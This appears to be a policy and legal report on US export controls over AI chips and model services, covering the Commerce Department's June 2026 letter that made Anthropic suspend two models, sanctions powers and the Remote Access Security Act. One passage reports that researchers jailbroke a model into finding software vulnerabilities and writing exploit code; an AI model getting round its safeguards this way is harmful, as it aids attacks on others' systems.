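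Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country was prepared for the rule and would examine data centres more closely, while Indonesia said it was reviewing the effects on investment (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Both governments have a strong reason to cooperate, because BIS says that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on chips.

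Singapore's promise to act against companies that circumvent foreign laws has little bearing on the sales by OpenAI and Google, because a Chinese group's subsidiary isn't circumventing US export controls when it openly buys a lawful model service in Singapore.

### What Chinese developers expect

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power.

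That effect would be large, but it depends on a complete loss of access. The rule allows licences and does not restrict smaller rentals, and Moonshot may find capacity in the United States. Anonymous sources gave the estimate a week after the rule took effect, before the deadline for existing services.

Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5 and then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year. One of the newspaper's sources said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the model was already late before the rule could have had much effect. This was partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation. In the meantime, Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size.

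Zhipu's experience suggests that access to American models and access to American chips both affect how quickly Chinese developers can work. This makes the rule's effect harder to measure, because two things are causing delays at once.

### One customer and four purchases

Suppose Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary wants to buy 1,000 H100s, rent 1,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre, get a copy of a closed American model's weights, or use that model through an API. The table shows when US export controls ordinarily require a licence. It assumes that the subsidiary is not on the Entity List and that BIS has not imposed a special requirement by letter.

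| Purchase | Before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for its own use in Singapore | Licence needed because of its parent | Licence needed because of its parent and, separately, because of the destination |
| Rented chips in Malaysia | No licence needed | Licence needed for chips that will provide the service; existing services have until 17 February 2027 to get one |
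| Model weights | No licence needed in practice, because BIS did not enforce its control on them | No licence needed; BIS has removed the control |
| Model service run in the United States | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Model service run in Malaysia | No licence needed for the service | Unsettled if the subsidiary's use exceeds the threshold; otherwise section 744.24 does not apply |

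The treatment of chips has changed least. The additional requirement for Singapore matters more to local companies, which did not need a licence before.

The rules on renting have changed the most. The subsidiary's 1,000 rented H100s provide about 15.8 million units of TPP, well over the threshold. If it rented 700 instead, the total would be about 11.1 million, and section 744.24 would not apply unless the operator had to count other chips. Without an American parent, the operator would still need a licence to import new chips into Malaysia.

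Buying the weights could be less useful than it appears in the table. The subsidiary would need chips to run the model, and it would again need a licence to buy them or to rent more than about 760 H100s in Malaysia. It could run the model on fewer H100s, or on Chinese-made chips if it could adapt the software. It might also send the weights to its parent, which already has chips in China.

With a model service, the developer supplies both the model and the chips. A developer that runs the service in Malaysia and is worried about the broad reading of section 744.24 can move the subsidiary's requests to a data centre in Virginia.

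## Existing government powers over model services

A developer can avoid the November 2026 rule by running its model in the United States, but some government powers apply wherever the chips are. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of them to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models worldwide within hours. The executive branch can also restrict what Americans do for certain foreign users, ban services under emergency legislation, and make cloud companies check who their customers are. It can do all of this without a new law, but it is doubtful whether any of these powers could have stopped OpenAI from selling to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary.

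### The letter that took two models offline

BIS usually creates controls by publishing rules. But the EAR also let it privately inform a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular item, use or user. These "is informed" letters take effect immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department has sent them fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, and public restrictions have often followed. In August 2022, for example, BIS wrote to Nvidia about its best AI chips six weeks before issuing its first broad chip controls.

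Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export, reexport or transfer either model, including through deemed exports. The requirement covered every country and every "foreign person", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Lutnick also warned of criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way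 to check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. The letter was therefore not about Chinese-owned customers in particular, but it matters for the Singapore sales because the government used an export control to stop people from using a model that stayed on its developer's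 servers.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a "military-intelligence end user" or serve a "military-intelligence end use" in certain countries, including China and Russia. A military-intelligence end user is, roughly, an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation within a country's armed forces.

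The other ground was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

Both grounds are open to challenge. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported cyberattack capabilities gave the concern about foreign military intelligence some factual basis, but it knew of no precedent for using that concern to restrict all foreigners worldwide. The government could answer that a narrower order would have been easy to evade because military spies hide their identities when they sign up.

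Four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they said the Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler told the House in July that the department's letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. That may be right for an ordinary "is informed" letter, but the answer is weaker if the department was also relying on the emerging-technology provision.

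### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The more serious legal doubt is whether the licence requirement could cover the service Anthropic switched off, because Fable 5's ordinary customers used the model over the internet and never received its weights. IAPS reports that the letter described the restricted act as "sending or taking of the model out of the United States", and finds it unclear whether this includes remote use. But Mayer Brown reads the letter as treating API access as a "release" of the model.

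A second letter, dated 26 June, supports Mayer Brown's reading. In it, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). These organisations were regaining access to a model on a server, so the exemption would have done little for them if only exporting the weights had required a licence.

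Whether BIS has the authority to control access in this way is a separate question. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three things the government might have been trying to control: the model's weights, its dangerous answers, and all foreign access to it. Export law fits the weights best, but controlling them would not affect customers who use the model through an API. The law could also cover dangerous answers, since some of them, such as instructions for a cyberattack tool, might themselves be controlled technology. A ban on all foreign access is the hardest to justify because most of what people ask a model for is harmless. The government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

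Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak too. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because nothing has been revealed yet. A ban on all foreign access restricts people because of answers the model has not written and may never write. The letter also did not name the controlled items that those answers might help someone make.

The government might have a stronger argument based on distillation, in which a customer uses a model's answers to train an imitation. The customer arguably obtains some of the model's technology without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. On this view, letting customers use a model does not disclose its technology merely because they could laboriously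 copy it.

The comparison is limited because a company that sends object code to Singapore is still exporting software, whereas an API customer there doesn't receive the model in either form. The government would have to argue that training an imitation, with different weights and only some of the original's abilities, amounts to receiving the original. That would be a large change from BIS's opinions on cloud computing, which were still on its website when the letter went out. Mayer Brown also points out that a bill in Congress would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that legislators think BIS needs more authority than it has.

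The Harvard Law Review suggests another defence for Anthropic, that the EAR do not apply to published software. But the developer of a closed model can't easily claim both that its customers never receive the model and that it has published the model by letting them use it.

### Release to foreign nationals inside the United States

The letter affected people inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, under which revealing controlled technology to a foreign person in the country counts as an export. The rule treats the export as going to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. An engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. The equivalent disclosure outside the United States is a "deemed reexport", as when a Singapore company shows controlled American technology to a Chinese employee.

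US citizens, lawful permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are not foreign persons. Whether a company is a foreign person depends on where it is incorporated. The table applies the June letter to five recipients, assuming that using a model counts as an export or a release.

| Recipient | Foreign person? | Did Anthropic need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen in California with US permanent residence | No | No |
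| Canadian engineer in California on a temporary work visa | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba subsidiary incorporated in Singapore | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba subsidiary incorporated and operating in Delaware | No | Not for the company itself, but for its foreign employees |
| American citizen working in Singapore | No | Yes, because the model would be going abroad |

The deemed-export rule is therefore a poor way to identify a Chinese group's subsidiaries, because it ignores who owns a company. It would treat an Alibaba subsidiary in Delaware as American and a Canadian-owned company in Toronto as foreign.

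A deemed export normally needs a licence only if sending the same technology to the foreign recipient's country would need one. The June letter required a licence for every country, so it applied to citizens of close allies, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights alone could have stopped some of the researchers best able to fix the problem from working on the model. The deemed-export rule fits these employees better than it fits customers, because people who work on a model may see its weights or code.

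### How the government lifted the requirement

Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted the trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The government lifted the rest of the requirement on 30 June, and customers could use Fable 5 again the next day.

According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the final letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new safety filter that it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It promised to give officials computing power for their own tests and early access to some future models.

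The Commerce Department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane notes that the department set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, said the administration's handling of AI illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", quoted in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

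Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued that the government had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Such cases are hard to win because the Act exempts most export control decisions from ordinary court review, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. The government lifted the requirement a week after Legion sued, so most of what the company had asked the judge to do was no longer needed.

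### A letter about Alibaba

BIS could write a much narrower letter to OpenAI, requiring a licence to supply its models to Alibaba and the companies Alibaba owns. OpenAI could comply by refusing a customer it already knew, without switching off the models for everyone. It would still have to look for Alibaba employees using other names, but that is easier than checking every user's nationality.

A narrow letter would also fit section 744.22 better than the June letter did, because China is one of the countries the section covers. BIS would still need a reason to think that Alibaba might pass the service or its results to Chinese military intelligence. The Pentagon's published grounds for listing Alibaba would not be enough by themselves, because they concern its links to the industry ministry and to the body that oversees state-owned companies. BIS might have better, unpublished evidence.

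The letter would leave the dispute about access unresolved. OpenAI could argue that it wasn't exporting anything to the subsidiary and keep selling. But if a court disagreed, the company and its executives could face criminal penalties, and few companies would take that risk to keep one customer. A legally doubtful letter can therefore be effective as long as the recipient prefers not to test its legality. Anthropic publicly objected to the June letter but obeyed it within hours.

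The government may be able to get developers to restrict access without sending a letter. Spencer Fane reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after a government request. Kessler told the House in July that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that has seen what happened to Anthropic has good reason to agree to a request about Alibaba.

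However, a letter binds only the company that receives it. If OpenAI closed the subsidiary's account, the subsidiary could turn to Google, or to Microsoft for OpenAI's own models. BIS would have to write to each of them, and to any new seller. Officials could instead publish a control that applies to every company. Mayer Brown suggests using the EAR's 0Y521 series, a temporary category for items that BIS wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. A listing would show all developers which models the government was worried about, but it would not make API access an export.

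### Restrictions on what Americans do

Section 744.6 of the EAR avoids this problem because it applies to people's conduct, whether or not an item is involved. It requires "US persons" to get a licence before they knowingly support certain activities. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone in the United States. "Support" includes performing a service that a person knows may help with one of these activities. OpenAI is a US person, and answering a customer's questions is a service, wherever the customer and the servers are.

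Support is a broad term, but the activities it applies to are much narrower, mainly concerning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and military intelligence in China and certain other countries. If OpenAI knew that Alibaba's subsidiary was using its model to help design a missile for China, it would already need a licence to continue. It doesn't need one to help the subsidiary write advertisements, or even improve a competing AI model.

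BIS has interpreted the section broadly before. In October 2022 it told US persons that they needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, because such help could contribute to weapons or military-intelligence uses. The restriction applied even when the equipment was not subject to the EAR. For example, an American engineer needed a licence to service a foreign-made machine in a covered Chinese factory. Within days, American toolmakers were pulling staff out of some Chinese plants.

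BIS could try the same approach with model services by telling US persons that supplying powerful models to Chinese-headquartered companies may support military intelligence. It would probably argue, as Anthropic did for its own ownership rule, that Beijing can require Chinese companies to cooperate with its security services. But this argument applies to nearly everything Americans sell to Chinese companies. A court might accept that a factory making advanced chips is closely enough connected to weapons, but doubt that a shopping company's customer-service chatbot is.

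The Export Control Reform Act lists the subjects on which BIS may restrict US persons' conduct, and competition in AI isn't one of them. Congress widened the list in December 2022 from foreign military intelligence services to foreign military, security and intelligence services. BIS proposed rules to use the wider power in July 2024 but does not appear to have finalized them. Even under those rules, officials would have to link Alibaba's use of a model to one of those services.

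In a comment on the October 2023 chip controls, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said that BIS would need to rely on existing and new US-person controls if it wanted to use its current authorities to stop Chinese companies from renting controlled chips outside China. BIS could restrict a whole country's access to advanced chips, or particular users' access to all chips. Both options would depend on how well cloud companies could identify customers who hid their location or name.

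CSET advised against either. It thought few Chinese companies were likely to be renting controlled chips from American providers, and that the headquarters test had already dealt with the most worrying case, Chinese cloud companies building data centres abroad. A ban on renting could also push customers towards foreign suppliers, speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, and leave the US government knowing less about Chinese AI.

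The first of these reasons is weaker now, because King's estimate of the US computing power that China rents implies a much larger problem. BIS also found a way to restrict renting without US-person controls, by controlling the chips that go into data centres. The other reasons also apply to model services, and customers may find substitutes for these more easily, since they can switch from one API to another in an afternoon, while few companies can supply tens of thousands of advanced chips.

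For the sale to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, section 744.6 has a clear advantage over an "is informed" letter about the model, because OpenAI could not argue that nothing left the United States. BIS can also send letters under this section, so it would not have to restrict every American company at once. But it would need a better reason than Alibaba's size or nationality. The control might miss some sales by foreign subsidiaries of American developers, since a company incorporated abroad is not a US person. This gap is small if American staff run the service or the servers are in the United States.

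### Sanctions on services

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President restrict transactions with foreign countries and their nationals after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes mainly from abroad. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most of the resulting sanctions. The Act covers services as well as goods, so officials could use it to restrict a model service without showing that the service was an export under the EAR.

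The closest precedent is a ban on certain software services to Russia. On 12 June 2024 the Treasury prohibited Americans from supplying anyone in Russia with IT consultancy and design services. It also banned IT support and cloud-based services for programs that businesses use to manage work such as accounts and supplies, or for design and manufacturing. The ban took effect that September and covered software that Russian customers used online without downloading it.

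The Commerce Department and the Treasury announced controls on the same kinds of software on the same day, under two different laws. Commerce restricted copies sent to Russia, and the Treasury restricted the service. Model weights and API access differ in the same way, since weights can be sent as a copy and API access is a service.

However, the Russian ban as written would not have stopped the Singapore sales, because it applies to services for people located in Russia. In guidance on similar bans on accounting and consulting services, the Treasury said that Americans could serve a Russian-owned company outside Russia if they were not indirectly supplying someone inside the country. The same rule for China would let OpenAI sell to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary for the subsidiary's own work, but OpenAI would have to stop if it knew that the subsidiary was passing the service on to engineers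 in Hangzhou.

The President could issue an order that covered the subsidiary too. It could ban model services to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, or to companies on the 1260H list and those they own. Sanctions can be limited to one kind of transaction. Under an existing ban, for example, Americans may not trade the securities of certain Chinese companies but can still do other business with them.

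The President could also have the Treasury block Alibaba entirely. This would immediately cover the Singapore subsidiary through the 50% ownership test and apply to every American seller. But it would also stop nearly all other American business with Alibaba, one of the world's largest online retailers. The administration has twice suspended the Affiliates Rule, apparently because of trade talks with Beijing, so it seems unlikely to block Alibaba over API access.

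Any such order would require a declared emergency. According to Harvard Law Review, Executive Order 13873, which declared one over threats to American information technology, is a poor fit because its purpose was to restrict imports. President Biden's 2023 order on investment in China may fit better because it declared an emergency over advances by "countries of concern" in sensitive technologies, including AI. The President could also declare a new emergency, and courts rarely question whether one exists.

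### The exemption for information

The main legal doubt about sanctions comes from an exemption that Congress added to IEEPA in 1988 and widened in 1994. The President may not use the Act to regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format and whether or not they are for sale. The Act's examples include publications, films, photographs and news feeds. Congress wanted to stop sanctions from interfering with the exchange of ideas, even with hostile countries.

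Much of a model's output looks like information in the everyday sense. An essay on Chinese history that OpenAI sends to a customer in Singapore seems to deserve at least as much protection as the same text in a magazine. Harvard Law Review calls both Fable 5 and its outputs "arguably informational materials". Legion LegalTech made the same argument in its suit against the Commerce Department's order.

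The Treasury has long read the exemption more narrowly. Its regulations generally protect only materials that were complete at the time of the transaction, not work that an American creates or substantially changes for a foreign customer. On this reading, selling a finished book to Iran is exempt, but writing one to order for an Iranian publisher may not be. A model's answer does not exist until the customer asks for it, so it looks more like the book written to order. The regulations also generally exclude software subject to the EAR from the exemption, which could rule out many programs that a model writes.

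Courts have sometimes taken a broader view. In 2020 President Trump used IEEPA to try to ban TikTok, but federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the restrictions. They found that the government was at least indirectly regulating the exchange of videos and other informational materials. Congress passed a separate law about TikTok in 2024.

The TikTok cases would help an opponent of sanctions on model services, but TikTok mostly carries material that its users make and share with one another, while OpenAI performs work for a paying customer, such as correcting a program or analyzing the customer's private data. The government would have the best chance of defending a ban that covered only work of this kind, such as coding or fine-tuning, and not general conversation. But the same API supplies both, so OpenAI would have to sort the requests or refuse the customer altogether. A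 refusal would again raise the question of whether the government was indirectly restricting information.

This doubt applies less to the Russian ban, which covers specific types of business software with fairly definite functions, not a system that can write about any subject.

### Rules on identifying customers

The government could also require sellers to identify their customers. BIS proposed this for cloud companies in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal relied on IEEPA and two executive orders. The first, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, dealt with foreign hackers who rented American servers for attacks and quickly moved on to others. The second was President Biden's October 2023 order on AI.

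American IaaS providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers when they opened an account and while they kept it, and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. These requirements were a response to hackers who rented American machines through foreign resellers that kept no useful records.

Providers would also have had to report to the Commerce Department when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks. If a foreign reseller refused to supply these reports, the American provider would have had to stop it from reselling the service.

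The proposal also contained two "special measures" beyond identification. After an investigation, the Commerce Secretary could have prohibited or set conditions on accounts for people in a foreign jurisdiction where many customers or resellers used American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. The Secretary could also have applied the same restrictions to a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct.

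BIS had asked for comments on an earlier outline in 2021 and received 21 comments. Most commenters who discussed current practice said providers normally collected an email address and a payment method, but that the information collected was not standardised. Some doubted that identity checks would catch skilled attackers, who could use false documents. BIS offered an exemption to providers with good enough abuse-prevention programmes, partly to reduce the cost.

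The Commerce Department did not finish the rule under Biden. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office, in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training and the duties concerning resellers. The 2021 order still provides a basis for identity checks and special measures, but no final rule appears to have followed. American cloud companies therefore have no general duty under this proposal to verify foreign customers. Specific export controls can still require checks, as BIS's January 2026 rule on chips for China does.

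Even a completed rule would have had little effect on OpenAI's sale to Alibaba's subsidiary. The 2021 order defines IaaS as a service on which customers can run software they choose. An API customer uses a model the seller has chosen, so an ordinary model service would fall outside the definition. Commenters disagreed about whether the rule should cover companies that offer only PaaS or SaaS. Buying OpenAI's models through Microsoft would also fall outside the definition, although Microsoft would have to identify the subsidiary if the subsidiary also rented machines from it.

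BIS could write a new rule for model services, but OpenAI already knew it was selling to Alibaba's subsidiary, so verifying the customer's identity would not have given it a reason to close the account. The special measures might have given it one if the government could show that Alibaba had used cloud services for malicious cyber activity. Distillation by an openly identified customer would be a difficult case, because the customer may have broken its contract without gaining unauthorized access to any system.

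Identity checks would be more useful against the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, because each account would need a different company registration and a real director, which are much harder to supply than a new email address. Resellers could still buy access under their own names and pass it on, so the checks would have to cover their customers too.

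## Bills in Congress on remote access and model copying

The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic depended on the doubtful idea that using a model on its developer's server counts as an export. Congress could settle the question by changing the law. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control the use of an item over a network. The House of Representatives has passed a version that appears to cover model services, but the Senate version does not cover them. Other bills would have the government punish companies that copy American models by distillation, without restricting access to the models.

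### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

The Export Control Reform Act lets the government control exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Both versions of the bill would add remote access to that list and to the Act's provisions on licences, enforcement and penalties. BIS could then require a licence for remote access, as it does for shipments. A seller that knowingly ignored the requirement could face criminal penalties of up to $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

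After this change, BIS could require a licence even where there was no export, so its opinions on cloud computing would matter much less.

Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the House bill in April 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House had also passed an earlier bill, described in Akin's *Remote Access Bill Passes House*, but it stalled in the Senate. Two Republican and two Democratic senators, led by David McCormick, introduced the Senate version on 17 December 2025.

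Both versions went to the Senate Banking Committee. The law firm Freshfields, in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), reported at the end of July that the Senate had not yet voted. The firm thought the bill had a "meaningful chance" of becoming law. Neither version appears to have become law since.

Congress could also put the measure into the annual defence authorisation act, which it nearly always passes. In June 2026, Lawler drafted an amendment that would have added the Act to a larger bill, apparently the defence act. According to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026), legislators moved in July to include three export control measures aimed at China, but the Remote Access Security Act does not seem to have been one of them. The two chambers were still reconciling their defence bills in October, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's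 *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### Which items, services and people

The two versions have the same name and purpose but give BIS very different amounts of power.

The House version of the *Remote Access Security Act* applies to any item within US export jurisdiction, including EAR99 items. The Senate version (2025) applies only to items on the Commerce Control List. That list still includes many everyday programs that encrypt data, even though sellers can send them to most countries without a licence. Congress could also limit the Act to AI chips, which IAPS considered but did not recommend.

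The versions differ even more on services. The House bill covers access through a "network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service", which would include almost anything a person can do online. The Senate bill covers only IaaS, as defined by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Office of Senator McCormick (2025) gives servers, processors and storage as examples. The bill also adopts any later NIST publication that replaces the current one, so NIST could change the scope of BIS's power by revising a technical definition.

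The House bill applies to access by any "foreign person", which includes a Canadian bank as well as a Chinese technology company. The Senate bill applies to a "foreign person of concern". That term means the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, people subject to their jurisdiction, and companies that are located or headquartered in those countries or whose ultimate parent company is. Hong Kong and Macau count as part of China.

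Some House members may have misunderstood this difference. In the floor debate (Congressional Record, 2026), Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, said the bill defined remote access as access by "foreign persons of concern" from those countries. That description fits the Senate bill, but the text before the House had no such limit.

Both bills would therefore cover Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, the House bill because the subsidiary is incorporated abroad and the Senate bill because its ultimate parent is in Hangzhou. A locally owned company in Singapore would fall only under the House bill. The Senate bill would also cover foreign-owned companies located in China, such as an American manufacturer's subsidiary in Shanghai.

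A Singapore start-up with Chinese founders is harder to classify under the Senate bill. The company has no Chinese parent, but its founders might count as people "subject to the jurisdiction" of the Chinese government because they are still Chinese citizens. A seller would have to decide whether it was serving the company or its founders.

The Senate bill applies only when the user is outside the United States, so it would not cover engineers in California who rent chips in Virginia for a Chinese company. The House bill requires only that the user and the item be in different places.

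Finally, both bills require the Commerce Secretary to find that the use of the item presents a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Under the House bill, the use need only be one that "could pose" such a risk, while under the Senate bill it must have "demonstrated" one. The Senate bill gives specific examples, such as training a model that makes it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, or conducting surveillance designed to undermine human rights. The list is illustrative, but it suggests that the senators were more concerned about dangerous uses than about commercial competition.

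### Five things a subsidiary might use

Suppose Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary wants to use five services that run on computers in Virginia. The table shows whether each version would let BIS require a licence, assuming the Secretary has made the necessary finding about risk. The last column adds PaaS to the Senate bill, as IAPS has proposed.

| What the subsidiary uses | House bill | Senate bill | Senate bill with IAPS's change |
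|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rented H100 chips, with its own software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A managed platform for training models on the same chips | Yes | No | Yes |
| A closed American model through an API | Apparently yes | No | Probably not |
| Export-controlled chip-design software on the seller's server | Yes | No | Probably not |
| An online spreadsheet | Yes, in principle | No | No |

The sponsors of both bills talk most about rented chips. BIS's November 2026 rule already covers large rentals abroad, but not chips that an American cloud company keeps in Virginia. Either bill would let BIS treat the two locations alike.

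The Senate bill's main weakness is that customers who could not get a licence to rent bare machines could buy a managed platform instead, perhaps from the same company. They would train the same model on the same chips, but the service would count as platform as a service (PaaS).

The House bill appears to reach the API sales that OpenAI and Google made. A closed model's weights in Virginia are an item subject to US jurisdiction, and the subsidiary's engineers use them over the internet from another country. OpenAI could argue that a customer who sends questions has access only to the answers, not to the weights. But the House definition also refers to the risk from "the use of the item", which suggests that using something remotely is a way of accessing it. IAPS also thinks the definition appears to cover SaaS.

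The API is not IaaS because the customer cannot choose what software the machines run, so the Senate bill does not cover it. BIS could not change this by putting model weights back on the control list. If Congress added SaaS to the bill but kept its limit to listed items, BIS would have to either relist the weights or argue that an API customer is accessing the chips, which are on the list.

The Senate bill leaves out chip-design software, which is strange because some of it is already on the control list. A seller that needed a licence to send a program to a Chinese design company could still let the company use it on the seller's own server. The result might change if the company rented bare machines with the program already installed, since it would then be using a listed item through IaaS.

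The table includes the spreadsheet because no rule in the House bill excludes it. An ordinary spreadsheet seems unlikely to pose a serious risk to national security, but the bill leaves that judgement to the Commerce Secretary.

### How broad the law should be

Supporters of a broad law think regulation should depend on what a customer can do, not on how the seller delivers it. "You can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either," Representative Bill Huizenga said in the House debate. Baumgartner proposed more generally that the government should be able to control remote access to any technology whose export it can prohibit.

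This argument is strong for computing power, since a rented chip and an owned chip do the same arithmetic, and it also works for chip-design software. It works less well for models, because the government doesn't currently prohibit OpenAI from sending most of its weights to Singapore. The test under Baumgartner's rule, though, is whether the government has the power to prohibit the export, and it does.

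A narrow law would also push business towards the services it left out. Cloud companies change their products often, and a service can move from one of NIST's categories to another without much change in what the customer gets. If Congress lists the services the law covers, it may have to amend the list every few years.

The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) argued in June that BIS had no authority to require a licence when foreign companies train models on controlled chips through the cloud. The November rule has since closed part of this gap, which slightly weakens the case for the bill. But direct authority from Congress would give controls on renting chips a firmer legal basis and let BIS extend them to data centres in the United States.

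The main objection to the House bill is that it gives the executive branch power over ordinary software. Most business software now runs online, and the bill would let officials restrict a foreign customer's use of any of it after one finding about risk. Courts would have little chance to examine that finding. The Commerce Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules but would not need their approval.

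BIS already has similar power over software that customers download, and it hasn't used that power to control spreadsheets in general. The House bill would therefore mostly extend an existing power to software that runs on the seller's server. But a new control could disrupt online customers more. They may lose access within hours, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026, while customers who have downloaded a program can usually keep running it.

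Cloud companies would also have to find out much more about their foreign customers, even before BIS restricted anything. They have built their compliance systems on the understanding, nearly twenty years old according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, that selling computing power is not an export.

The House bill could make this worse by defining remote access as access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", which on a natural reading describes the customer's state of mind. It is unclear what using a chip negligently would mean, or whether a seller would be responsible for failing to notice that a customer was Chinese. The bill does say that this wording does not lower the standard for criminal liability.

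IAPS proposed a middle course: keeping the Senate bill's limit to the Commerce Control List but extending the covered services to PaaS, including managed services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate an artificial intelligence model". This would close the gap for training platforms but leave out most finished software.

The meaning of "operate" could be disputed. A company that runs its own copy of a model on a managed platform clearly operates it, while a company that sends requests to OpenAI's model probably does not, because OpenAI operates the model. But businesses often connect an API to their own software and have the model work through thousands of tasks without anyone watching, and a lawyer could argue that they are operating it in every practical sense. If Congress wants to exclude ordinary API access, it should do so explicitly.

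IAPS's wording would cover fine-tuning more clearly. BIS could require a licence before a developer trained a copy of its model on Alibaba's data, while the same subsidiary could keep using the standard model. This distinction makes sense if the main worry is computing power, since fine-tuning takes more of it and gives the customer more control, but it makes less sense if the worry is that Alibaba will learn from the model's answers.

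IAPS did not reject all controls on model services. It suggested that Congress could use the bill to specify what BIS may and may not do about them, so that officials would rely less on powers poorly suited to models. The House bill gives BIS power over model services without setting those limits, and the Senate bill neither grants the power nor sets the limits.

### What BIS would still have to do

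Enacting the House bill would not immediately stop OpenAI from selling to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. Freshfields points out that the bill does not specify which countries or items BIS should control, or what licences it should require. BIS would have to decide this in later rules.

To restrict the Singapore sales, the Commerce Secretary would first have to find that the use of certain models could pose a serious risk. BIS would then have to describe those models, perhaps by the amount of computing used to train them, as it did in the abandoned control on weights. BIS would also have to choose which customers to restrict. The House bill would let it restrict every foreigner or only companies that fall under the headquarters test, and it could exempt small users or harmless purposes. BIS might also use its new authority in a letter to one developer, which would be much harder to challenge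 than the letter it sent in June.

BIS could also leave the authority unused, much as it declined to enforce its control on model weights. An administration that wants a trade agreement with Beijing would have a reason to do so.

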